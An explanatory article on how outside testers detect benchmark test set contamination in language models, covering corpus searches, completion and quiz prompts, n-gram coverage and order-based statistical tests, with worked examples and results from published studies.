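# Detecting Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models

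## What test set contamination is and what an outside tester can see

Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) or GSM8K (math word problems). Test set contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's test questions or close variants of them. A contaminated model can answer partly from memory, so its score may overstate how well it would do on new questions.

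Contamination is hard to avoid because developers train models on enormous collections of web text, and the benchmarks are on the web too. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiled 566 entries from 23 contributors. In 317 of the entries, contributors reported finding at least some of a test set in a training corpus or a model.

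Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from how a model behaves. They ask it to complete test examples, measure the probability it assigns to the test text, or check whether that probability is higher when the examples are in their published order than when they are shuffled.

### Forms of contamination

Take this multiple-choice question: "What is the difference between the flow of charge in a direct-current circuit and in an alternating-current circuit?" The right option is that charge flows one way in the first and keeps reversing in the second. Training data could give this away in several forms:

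- A verbatim copy. A web page or code repository reprints the question and its options, often with the answer marked.
- A paraphrase or translation. The same question appears in other words, or in Arabic.
- The source text. A physics textbook explains the two kinds of current without asking anything.
- The answer alone. An answer key gives "question 14: B", or a data file pairs the question's identifier with the correct option.

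*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions, and synthetic training data, which can all remain after a developer deletes the original questions.

Source text is the debatable case, since reading a textbook is also how people learn physics. The example above follows an item in *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a tool for approximate search in very large corpora. The search found a sentence explaining that charges in a direct-current circuit flow in one direction. It was classed as "semantic contamination" in the manual check, but learning from such a sentence could equally be called studying. The label is easier to defend when the source is the passage a question was written from.

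### How much exposure raises a score

Contamination most obviously raises a test score through recall, when the model reproduces an answer it has memorised. But a model can also memorise contaminated items without answering them any better, as Magar and Schwartz found in earlier work that Braun (2026) draws on in *Excess Separability*. Proof that a question was in the training data therefore doesn't establish how much the score changed.

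Estimating that is awkward with real benchmarks, because leaked questions may also be older, easier or more famous than clean ones. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, got round this by inventing the questions and controlling which models trained on them:

1. Singh generated 2,048 small programming tasks, half of them SQLite database queries and half Python data transformations. Each has a missing value, an arbitrary key and four candidate values. Only a private registry links the key to the right candidate, so no amount of skill will produce the answer.
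2. A program ran all four candidates on hidden test data. Singh kept only tasks where exactly one candidate passed everything.
3. For each model and task type, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model). Adapter A got the answers to one half of the tasks and adapter B got the other half. The training records came in two formats, the full task with its answer and a bare lookup from key to answer, and each record appeared 32 times.
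4. Both adapters then attempted every task 16 times. The effect of exposure is the difference in accuracy on the same task between the adapter that had trained on its answer and the one that had not.

Singh also tested a reworded version of each task and a version with renamed tables or data fields.

| Model | Tasks | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain (points) | Gain, reworded | Gain, renamed |
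|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQLite | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQLite | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

All twelve 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Each task is its own control, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gains. The result is good evidence that exposure by itself raises scores, even after rewording.

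The effect sizes are much less likely to hold in other settings. Singh added the answers during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), not during pretraining on web text, and each answer appeared 64 times across the two formats. Singh ran the adapters with scale factors between 0.28 and 0.44, and other settings would presumably have given different numbers. The unexposed models could do no better than chance, whereas on a real benchmark a model can already answer many of the questions, so exposure can raise its score less.

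Two studies with real benchmarks suggest that training on variants of test questions, not just exact copies, can affect scores. In one, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on items equivalent in content to test questions but worded differently. Accuracy rose even on held-out questions from the same benchmark, by up to 22 percentage points in controlled experiments and by 10 to 11 points at realistic rates of contamination. The gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks, so they should not be read as a general improvement.

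Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models on English data mixed with Arabic translations of MMLU test questions. With all the translations included, Mistral's accuracy on the English test rose from 0.577 to 0.690, and the other three improved too. Of two detectors that work in English, one never beat chance on MMLU, and the other gave a clear signal only in some settings. On a second benchmark, where the model extracts the answer from a given passage, the effect on scores was erratic, and one model got much worse.

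### Checking the training corpus

A developer who has the training corpus can search it directly for the test questions. The standard method is to look for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that appear in both. In the best-known version, from 2020, the developers of OpenAI's GPT-3 looked for shared runs of 13. Sainz and colleagues list other rules in use, including a 50-character match for GPT-4.

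A small rewording can defeat a search for shared runs of 13 words. The question about electric current has 18 words (counting hyphenated words as one), so it contains six such runs. All six include the word "charge", so replacing it with "electricity" breaks every match. A translation shares no runs with the original. Searching for shorter runs catches more rewording but also more coincidences. Developers balance these differently, so their contamination figures are often not comparable.

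A 2026 example shows a more elaborate check. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, describe a small model that the company Xpeng built for robots and cars. They searched the pretraining corpus for shared runs of five, giving more weight to rare ones, and computed

score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap.

They counted an item as contaminated if the score reached 0.8 or the answer overlap alone reached 0.5, and settled borderline cases with benchmark-specific rules and by hand. To catch rewording, they also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and passed close pairs to a language model and then to people.

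They then rescored the model without the flagged questions. GSM8K fell from 78.6 to 76.9, MBPP (short programming problems) rose from 45.0 to 47.3, and none of the eight benchmarks moved by more than 2.5 points. These small changes are only partly reassuring. Removing questions also changes how hard the remaining set is, which is probably why some scores rose. The search by meaning also covered only the fine-tuning data, so it could have missed paraphrases in the much larger pretraining corpus.

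Such paraphrases can be very common. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published fine-tuning data of the model Olmo 3 for items equivalent in content to test questions. They found equivalents for 76% of the CodeForces test set (competitive programming problems) and for the entire MBPP test set.

For an outsider the difficulty comes earlier, since without the corpus there is nothing to search.

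### What an outsider can query

A tester has one of three levels of access:

- The corpus itself, as with Olmo 3.
- Token probabilities. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes. The tester submits a text and gets back the probability that the model assigned to each token in it.
- Generated text only, as in an ordinary chat window.

Papers call both of the last two "black-box", meaning that the tester sees neither the weights nor the training data, and this causes confusion. Oren and colleagues use "black-box" in the title of their paper on the order test, which needs the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies. Braun calls that test the only option for a closed model, but Sainz and colleagues classify it as a method for open models. Their methods for closed models include Golchin and Surdeanu's completion prompts, which need only text.

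Current commercial interfaces support the second classification. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page documents an option to return log probabilities for the tokens the model writes, but none for the user's own text. An older interface, documented on OpenAI's *Create completion* page, has an "echo" setting that repeats the prompt in the response. Testers could combine it with the log probability setting to score text of their choice. But the documentation names only three models for that interface, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed a shutdown date of September 28, 2026 for all three. By November OpenAI no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns, so they are presumably gone.

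Google's Gemini models similarly return probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on the company's Vertex AI service, as *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) explains. Google Cloud's reference documentation specifies one entry per decoding step, so the entries are for generated tokens. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language page on using Claude through OpenAI's software library, lists the log probability field as always empty.

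As a partial workaround, if an interface shows alternative tokens, the tester can submit the first half of a question, request one more token, and check whether the true next token is among the alternatives. This takes one query per token and gives no probability when the true token is missing. A chat model may also reply to the fragment instead of continuing it. In practice, tests that need the probabilities of a whole benchmark work best on models whose weights the tester can download and run.

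### How testers express their results

A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a token or a text. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, which add up to −2.30, the log probability of the whole answer. A log probability closer to zero means that the model assigns the text a higher probability.

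A hypothetical test illustrates the next three terms. A tester rewords each of ten benchmark questions so that a model not trained on the questions is equally likely to give the higher log probability to either version. The model under test gives the higher log probability to the published wording for nine of the ten questions.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had not trained on the data. If the ten questions are independent, it is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. This is not the probability that the model is clean. The p-value is also valid only if the test's assumptions hold. For example, if the twins read a little awkwardly, a clean model will favour the originals too. One of Braun's p-values rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 after allowing for the uncertainty in a correction.

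The false positive rate is the share of clean models that a test wrongly flags as contaminated. If the tester declares contamination at a score of nine or more out of ten, the rate is 1.1%.

Power is the probability that the test detects contamination when it is present. Suppose a contaminated model favours the published wording 80% of the time. It will reach the threshold of nine out of ten questions only 38% of the time, so a negative result from such a small test is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. With 100 questions and a threshold of 62, the false positive rate stays near 1% and the power is almost 100%.

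AUC measures how well a score separates members (texts in the training data) from non-members. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Suppose two members score −1.0 and −2.0 and two non-members score −1.5 and −3.0. The member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### Why repeated text is easier to detect

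Each time a model trains on a text, its weights change to make that text slightly more probable. The effect of one exposure among trillions of tokens is small compared with the ordinary differences in how predictable texts are. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the average log probability per token is normally distributed across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one exposure raises a question's average by 0.02, the AUC for distinguishing seen from unseen questions is about 0.51. If a hundred exposures raise it by 1.0, the AUC is about 0.92.

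Experiments show the same pattern. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained small models on corpora with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. As the number of copies increased, the models assigned the test text higher probability and their scores rose, with a sharp improvement at around 100 copies. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

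A test set that appears only once or twice in the training data leaves very little to detect. Braun cites Duan and colleagues, who tried the standard probability scores on models with public training data and did barely better than chance. They think this is partly because the models went through the corpus only about once. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's internal activations, which a black-box tester can't see. Its AUC was only 0.540 for benchmarks inserted once and 0.519 for those inserted twice.

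Pooling results across a whole benchmark recovers some of the lost power, because a small effect on each question adds up over thousands of questions, but so does a small difference in style between the benchmark and the comparison text.

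## Asking the model to complete test examples

The simplest test requires only a chat window. The tester asks the model to write out part of a benchmark and compares the output with the original. A long, exact copy is hard to explain unless the model trained on the text.

Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, asked ChatGPT to generate the first examples of well-known datasets. For CoNLL-03, a set of news sentences with labelled names, ChatGPT reproduced the opening sentence of the training split ("EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb") with the right labels. It also reproduced examples from the validation and test splits, including one that mislabels China as a person. Sainz and colleagues called a model contaminated if it produced real examples, suspicious if it gave only the right format or identifiers, and clean otherwise.

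Tutorials and documentation probably quote the first lines of a dataset more than the rest. Sainz and colleagues found the first sentence of CoNLL-03, and nothing else from it, in ROOTS, the public training corpus of the model Bloom. A model trained on that corpus might therefore recite the opening without ever having seen the test set.

### Guided completion

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, instead drew examples at random and gave the model the beginning of each one:

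1. Draw ten examples from one split of a dataset.
2. Cut each example at a random point. For sentence pairs, keep the first sentence and remove the second.
3. Give the model a "guided instruction", which contains the dataset's name, the split, the example's label (if it has one) and the opening segment. Ask it to finish the example exactly as it appears in the dataset.
4. Compare the completion with the original ending.

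One of Golchin and Surdeanu's examples comes from WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In the first sentence, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and then "It waited at the top." The pair is labeled as one where the second sentence follows from the first. With the guided instruction, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", the dataset's exact wording. With a "general instruction", which asks for a completion without naming the dataset or split, GPT-4 wrote "The cat was at the top of the tree" and added "after being chased by the dog".

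They proposed two rules for deciding whether a whole split is contaminated.

Algorithm 1 checks whether the guided completions are closer to the originals than the general completions are. It measures closeness with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, or with BLEURT, a trained model that scores similarity of meaning and fluency. In the WNLI example, the general completion has 15 words, the original has 6, and they share 5 in order ("the cat at the top"). The usual ROUGE-L formula gives 2 × 5 / (15 + 6) = 0.48, compared with 1 for the guided completion. A bootstrap test then resamples the ten examples 10,000 times to see whether the guided completions' average advantage could be due to the choice of examples. A p-value of 0.05 or less counts as contamination.

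Algorithm 2 uses only the guided completions. GPT-4 checks whether each one matches the original, and the algorithm flags contamination if one of the ten is an exact match or two are near-exact matches. A near-exact match differs in wording but keeps most of the structure and meaning.

### Results on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

Golchin and Surdeanu tested two models on two splits of each of seven datasets, for 28 settings in total. Two human experts also read the completions and decided which splits were contaminated. The table shows how often each method agreed with them. The last row is an added baseline that calls every split clean.

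| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 with BLEURT | 11/14 | 9/14 |
| Algorithm 1 with ROUGE-L | 13/14 | 7/14 |
| Algorithm 2 | 14/14 | 13/14 |
| Always "clean" | 7/14 | 13/14 |

For GPT-4, the experts and Algorithm 2 flagged both splits of AG News (news articles) and WNLI, the test split of XSum (one-sentence summaries of BBC articles), and the training splits of two other datasets. For GPT-3.5, the experts flagged only the XSum test split. Algorithm 2 flagged nothing, so its score of 13/14 is no better than the baseline. ROUGE-L did worse because it also missed the XSum test split and wrongly flagged six others.

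Two further experiments checked the thresholds in Algorithm 2. In the first, Golchin and Surdeanu contaminated three separate copies of GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning each on 100 training examples from a different dataset. Each contaminated model then reproduced at least one of its examples exactly. For instance, given a sentence about the origin of twelve of Jupiter's moons, the original model paraphrased it, while the contaminated one wrote "Jupiter has twelve moons", as in the dataset. This shows that the method can work, but the conditions were favourable because the fine-tuning text stated the dataset and split next to every example, much as the guided instruction does. Copies on the web often won't include these labels.

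The second experiment used GSM8K because OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4's training data included most of the GSM8K training split. GPT-4 produced at least two near-exact matches. One question says that John writes 20 pages a day, and the prompt stopped at "How long will it take him to write 3". GPT-4 continued with "books of 400 pages each?", where the original has "books that are 400 pages each?", so it reproduced a number that would be hard to guess.

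### What a match proves

Golchin and Surdeanu report Algorithm 2's accuracy as 92% to 100%, but this measures how often it agreed with human experts about matches. The experts applied the same matching rule to the same completions, and nobody knew which splits were in the training data. If a model had trained on a split but reproduced none of it, the experts and the algorithm would both call the split clean, and that would count as a success. GPT-4's judging prompt also included matches the experts had already labelled, among them the sentence about the cat.

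A model could also easily guess some of the matches without having seen the dataset. In one near-exact match from the training split of RTE (another dataset of sentence pairs), the first sentence states that Nicolas Cage's new son and Superman were both named Kal-el. GPT-4 completed the pair with "Nicolas Cage's new son is named Kal-el", and the original is "Nicolas Cage's son is called Kal-el".

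The WNLI example has a similar problem, since its second sentence only replaces the pronoun with a noun. When Golchin and Surdeanu reversed the label, GPT-4 wrote "The dog waited at the top". It may have been following the WNLI pattern both times. That would also weaken Algorithm 1, which assumes that only contamination can explain an advantage for the guided instruction. Naming WNLI significantly raised GPT-3.5's ROUGE-L scores on both splits, although the experts found no matches in either.

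A model can guess the exact completion of a text it was not trained on. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of texts that models still completed after researchers had filtered them out of the training data. They include a calendar of December dates, the alphabet, and the terms of the first US presidents.

Other matches are much stronger evidence. GPT-4 reproduced the rest of an IMDB film review word for word, including an odd passage where the reviewer had replaced names with rows of dots. False alarms also seem rare with longer texts. In *Data Contamination Quiz* (2025), Golchin and Surdeanu repeated the completion test on 100 unseen examples in each of four settings and found no matches.

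A convincing match doesn't show how much of the split was in the training data. If one of ten examples matches, the 95% confidence interval for the share the model can reproduce is about 0.3% to 45%.

### Why a contaminated model may produce no match

Ten examples are a small sample. If a model can reproduce 5% of a split exactly, the chance that ten random draws include at least one such example is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If it can reproduce 20%, the chance is about 89%.

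The actual rates are often lower. In their later paper, Golchin and Surdeanu tried up to 100 examples per split and counted exact and near-exact matches together. GPT-4's completions matched for 15% of the examples from the WNLI validation split, 7% from the XSum test split and 3% from the AG News test split. Even if every match were exact, a random sample of ten examples would include at least one match about half the time for XSum and about a quarter of the time for AG News.

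Models also fail to reproduce text they were certainly trained on. For the same paper, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 examples each from two datasets released after the models' original training cutoffs. They then asked for completions of 100 of those examples, and no model matched more than one. At that rate, Algorithm 2 would miss the contamination at least 90% of the time.

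A model may fail to complete a test example it was trained on. One reason is that models mostly memorise text they have seen many times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) looked for training documents that a small open model could continue exactly, and typically found software licences and other boilerplate. Another reason is that developers filter what their models write. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed examples that the November version often refused to complete, which Golchin and Surdeanu attribute to new copyright protections.

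In *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) independently tested the guided completion method, unchanged, on the same version of GPT-4 with ten examples per split. They found no exact or near-exact matches in either split of AG News, both of which Golchin and Surdeanu had flagged. For the test split, chance could explain this, since at a 3% recitation rate 74% of ten-example samples contain no match. The original result looks lucky, because Golchin and Surdeanu found at least two near-exact matches in that split, which would happen in only 3.5% of samples at that rate.

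Samuel and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on known shares of six benchmarks, replacing the original answers with worked solutions. They then found no matches in any split, including those of two benchmarks they had used in full. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had four near-exact matches before the fine-tuning, so Algorithm 2 would have flagged it, but it had none after the model trained on a quarter of it.

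Algorithm 1 did little better. Its ROUGE-L version flagged only one of the six splits with known contamination, HumanEval, which it had already flagged before the fine-tuning. It also flagged the test split of ARC-Challenge (science questions), which was not in the fine-tuning data. This is a hard test, because the model saw each example only about three times and in an altered form. But the failure matters in practice, because developers often fine-tune on worked solutions.

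### Recognising the original wording

A model may recognise text it cannot reproduce. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore turned the task into a multiple-choice quiz. The options are the original example, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of these". The model answers with a single letter, which also avoids filters on copyrighted text.

Models tend to favour certain letters regardless of content, and the quiz has to correct for this:

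1. Give the model a version of the quiz with four reworded options and no original. On the AG News training split, GPT-4 chose A 29 times out of 100, "none of these" 71 times, and B, C and D never.
2. Put the original in each position that the model chose less often than chance. With the original in B, GPT-4 chose B 88 times. In C and D the figures were 80 and 75.
3. Report the highest figure as the maximum level of contamination. For the minimum, adjust it for how often the model chose that letter when the original was absent: (observed − baseline) / (1 − baseline). Here the baseline is zero, so both are 88%.

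The quiz did far better than completion on the models that Golchin and Surdeanu deliberately contaminated. The table gives the maximum estimates when all, half or none of the 100 quiz examples were in the training data.

| Model and dataset | Quiz, all seen | Quiz, half seen | Quiz, none seen | Completion, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 87% | 49% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 70% | 48% | 5% | 1% |
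| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 85% | 48% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 74% | 47% | 2% | 0% |

The estimates near 50% are less accurate than they look, because missed examples and false positives partly cancel out. On AuTexTification, GPT-3.5 picked the original for only 35 of the 50 examples it had trained on, and for 13 of the 50 it had not.

On real benchmarks the estimates are very high, ranging for GPT-4 from 51% to 95% across the test or validation splits of the seven datasets in the first paper. On HumanEval the quiz gives 57%, while OpenAI's search of the training data found about 25%. Golchin and Surdeanu take this as a sign that the quiz uncovers more contamination. OpenAI's search was only approximate, but the quiz may also overestimate contamination.

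Samuel and colleagues suggest that a model could pick out the original by its fluency, because text with substituted synonyms often reads less naturally. In their version of the quiz, Llama 2 chose the original for 75% of HumanEval examples before they fine-tuned it and 76% afterwards. On GSM8K's training split, accuracy fell from 60% to 37% after the model had trained on a quarter of it. Their version apparently had no "none of these" option, which would make guessing by fluency easier. The low figures for unseen examples in the table suggest that the original design is less vulnerable, at least on those two datasets.

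They also tried a quiz without any rewording, in which the model picks which of four examples comes next in the dataset. Most scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing. The main exception was IMDB, where Llama 3 scored 77% on the training split and 86% on the test split.

### Sampling many continuations

Golchin and Surdeanu collected one completion per example, at the setting that makes a model's output most predictable. Sampling repeatedly gives the model more chances to reproduce an example's ending. If it does so in 2% of attempts, 50 attempts will include at least one success about 64% of the time.

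Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, built a text-only test on this idea. They gave a model the first half of a document, sampled 50 or 100 continuations, and scored each by its overlap with the true second half. One of their measures is coverage:

coverage = words of the true ending that fall within a shared run of at least L words / all words of the true ending

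In the GSM8K example above, the true ending has six words and the longest shared run is "400 pages each". With L = 3, the coverage is 3/6, or 0.5. The document's final score is the highest score among its continuations, and a high score suggests that the document was in the training data.

On book excerpts, this family of measures separated famous works from books published after GPT-3.5's training with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.93. But a model may score higher on famous books partly because its training data includes so much writing about them. On Wikipedia, coverage reached an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 when the members were articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles from after March 2024. The AUC fell to 0.57 on a harder set that Hallinan and colleagues built from old and new versions of the same articles. Wording shared by the two versions may explain some of that fall, but much of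 the original 0.84 probably reflected differences in subject and date.

The cleanest comparison uses the Pile, a public corpus whose training and test portions come from the same sources. For the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, coverage had an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.54. AUCs were much higher for fine-tuning data, between 0.72 and 0.85 on the TÜLU models, but there the members and non-members came from different datasets.

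## Testing whether the model prefers the published order

In a completion test, someone has to judge which matches the model could have guessed. A test based on the order of the examples avoids this judgement and produces a p-value.

Benchmark authors usually publish the examples in a fixed order, and copies on the web tend to keep that order. A model trained on the file partly learns which example follows which. After reading example 7, it gives the opening words of example 8 a higher probability than it otherwise would. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by comparing the log probability of the file in its published order with its log probability after shuffling. Both versions contain the same examples, so it doesn't matter whether those examples are easy or famous, and the tester doesn't need a comparison set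 of unseen text.

### Exchangeability and the permutation test

A dataset is exchangeable if every ordering of its examples was equally likely before publication. Suppose a file has three examples, published in an order chosen at random from the six possible. A model that never saw the file may still assign higher probability to some orders, such as those that put two similar questions next to each other. But these probabilities cannot depend on the random choice, so the published order has a one in six chance of being the most probable under the model.

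The permutation test applies this reasoning to a sample of shuffles:

p = (number of shuffles scoring above the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If 3 out of 100 shuffles score above the published order, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest value 100 shuffles can give. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles, and the model has to process the whole file for each one.

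If the dataset is exchangeable, an uncontaminated model gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any model and any number of shuffles.

### The sharded test

Oren and colleagues' second test gives much smaller p-values for the same amount of computing:

1. Cut the file into blocks of consecutive examples.
2. Compute the log probability of each block in its published order.
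3. Shuffle the examples within each block several times, and average the log probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract that average from the figure for the published order.
5. Run a one-sided t-test on the differences, to see whether their mean is above zero by more than chance would explain.

Here is a made-up example with five blocks:

| Block | Published order | Mean of shuffles | Difference |
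|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −412.0 | −414.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | −388.5 | −389.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −430.2 | −433.2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | −401.7 | −401.2 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −395.4 | −397.0 | 1.6 |

The mean difference is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 1.329. The t-statistic is 1.4 / (1.329/√5), or 2.36, which with four degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.039. In block 4 the shuffles scored slightly better on average than the published order, but this test only requires the published order to beat the average shuffle fairly consistently across blocks, whereas the permutation test requires it to beat nearly every shuffle of the whole file.

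The sharded test has a weaker guarantee. Its t-test treats the mean difference as normally distributed, which is only approximately true for a limited number of blocks. Oren and colleagues prove that the false positive rate approaches the intended level as the number of blocks grows, assuming the examples are independent draws from one distribution. They promise "exact false positive guarantees" in the abstract of the conference version, but strictly speaking, only the permutation test has such a guarantee.

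### Results with planted test sets

To measure power, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and planted ten test sets in the data. They shuffled each test set before planting it, which guaranteed exchangeability. Most of the test sets had about 1,000 examples. The sharded test used 50 blocks, and the permutation test used 100 shuffles.

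| Test set | Copies | Permutation p | Sharded p |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 10 | 0.009 | 1.96 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.009 | 3.43 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Natural Questions | 10 | 0.009 | numerically zero |
| Four others | 50 or 100 | 0.009 | numerically zero |

Both tests missed all three test sets that appeared once in the training data and detected every set that appeared ten or more times. For these, the permutation test gave the smallest p-value its number of shuffles allowed. It would have needed more than 50 billion shuffles to match the sharded test's p-value for MNLI.

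In a second model, trained with one to seven copies of each test set, detection became reliable at around four copies. Oren and colleagues report in their conference slides a detection rate of around 50% for two to four copies. The paper's appendix lists only four test sets with two or four copies, so the rate probably means that about two of the four were detected, and the threshold is rough.

Oren and colleagues call reliable detection of a single copy an open problem, though they also cite earlier work in which one copy barely changed benchmark scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* suggests that a single copy can matter. One copy of the MATH test set in the training data was enough to bring a model's loss on the test text (a measure of how improbable the text is under the model) below the level that the fitted trend predicts for unlimited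 training on clean data. But lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, and the largest model tested had only 344 million parameters.

Oren and colleagues released their models so that others could look for a more sensitive test. Braun examined the models' internal activations but detected no contamination at either of the copy counts he tried.

### The audit of public models

Oren and colleagues then ran the sharded test on LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, using eight benchmarks. They added BioMedLM, trained only on biomedical text from PubMed, as a negative control. A low p-value for BioMedLM would suggest that a benchmark's order was never random. Excluding MMLU, BioMedLM's lowest p-value was 0.236.

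Testing the other four models on the seven benchmarks besides MMLU gave 28 p-values. The only one below 0.08 was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy (school science questions).

Running many tests is likely to produce a few low p-values by chance. Oren and colleagues ran 31 tests, including MMLU on three of the four models. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual cutoff of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0016, so Mistral's p-value of 0.001 is just low enough. But the right number of tests is debatable, because the three MMLU results each combine 43 separate files. Counting those files individually makes 157 tests and lowers the cutoff to about 0.0003, which Mistral's result misses. Oren and colleagues call the result borderline and do not present it as proof.

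MMLU needed special treatment because it consists of 57 files, one per subject, and some are clearly not in random order. Even BioMedLM's p-values were practically zero for the high school European history and world history files, probably because several consecutive questions refer to the same historical passage. Any model can predict the second such question more easily right after the first.

Oren and colleagues therefore excluded 14 files for which the test flagged BioMedLM or GPT-2 XL, which is older than MMLU. If they used a cutoff of 0.05, five or six files would fail by chance even with every file in random order, so some of the 14 probably didn't need to be excluded.

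Oren and colleagues combined the p-values for the remaining 43 files with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. The combined p-values were 0.014 for LLaMA2, 0.011 for Mistral and 0.362 for Pythia. LLaMA2's developers had also reported mild MMLU contamination. But choosing files by their test results breaks the formal guarantee, so they treat these figures as only suggestive.

The non-significant results don't rule out contamination. Oren and colleagues infer from the planted test sets that the models are unlikely to have seen most of these benchmarks more than two to ten times, but this inference applies only to intact copies in the published order.

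### When the published order was never random

The history files show how the test can flag a clean model as contaminated. The audit by Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, may be a larger example of this error. They ran the test on seven models and seven multilingual benchmarks, and it flagged 45 of the 49 combinations. They conclude that newer models are contaminated with most of these benchmarks.

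This could be right, but Ahuja and colleagues report no negative control. One of their benchmarks, XQuAD, asks several questions about each paragraph, and if these sit together in the file, even a clean model would fail the test. They also take the similar results for base and instruction-tuned models as a sign that the contamination happened in pretraining, but a non-random order would produce the same pattern. An earlier, smaller study gives them some support. It found no sign of contamination in three older models on two of the benchmarks, XNLI and XStoryCloze, and a non-random order should have affected those models too, unless the smaller test was too weak to detect it.

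A negative control can settle such a case. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. It used a variant of the test that scores each item separately and then shuffles the scores, so any pattern in the scores along the file can affect the result. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the model LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002. BLIP-2, a general-purpose model with no documented training on medical questions, had a similar p-value (0.0016). Xu and colleagues therefore withdrew the contamination claim and attributed the result to the file, which groups questions by source slide.

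They also tried a second control, InstructBLIP, which had a p-value of 1.000. If they had used only that control, they would have had no reason to withdraw the finding. A high p-value for one control is therefore weak evidence that an order is random.

Oren and colleagues recommend that authors shuffle a dataset before releasing it and state publicly that they did. Shuffling guarantees that the published order is random, even if some questions share a passage. This does not help with benchmarks already in circulation.

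The test also can't detect contamination that leaves no trace of the published order. Braun points out that it misses paraphrases, copies in a different file format and examples the model saw one at a time. The last case is common in fine-tuning, where developers usually shuffle examples. The test also requires log probabilities, so in practice it mostly works on downloadable models.

### Shuffling the answer options

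*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) shuffles the answer options within each multiple-choice question instead of shuffling the questions. Four options can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The method computes the log probability of the question with its options in each order, and flags the question if the published order scores highest. If the benchmark's creators ordered the options at random, the published order will score highest for an uncontaminated model 1 time in 24, or 4.2%. The method doesn't depend on the order of the questions in the file, and it gives an estimate for each question instead of one result for the whole file.

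The method was tested on 1,000 MMLU questions after LLaMA2-7B had been trained further on 500 of them. It distinguished the two halves with 71% accuracy after one pass through the 500 training questions and 91% after ten. In the same test with Qwen2-7B and CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark similar to MMLU, accuracy rose from 60% after one pass to 97% after five.

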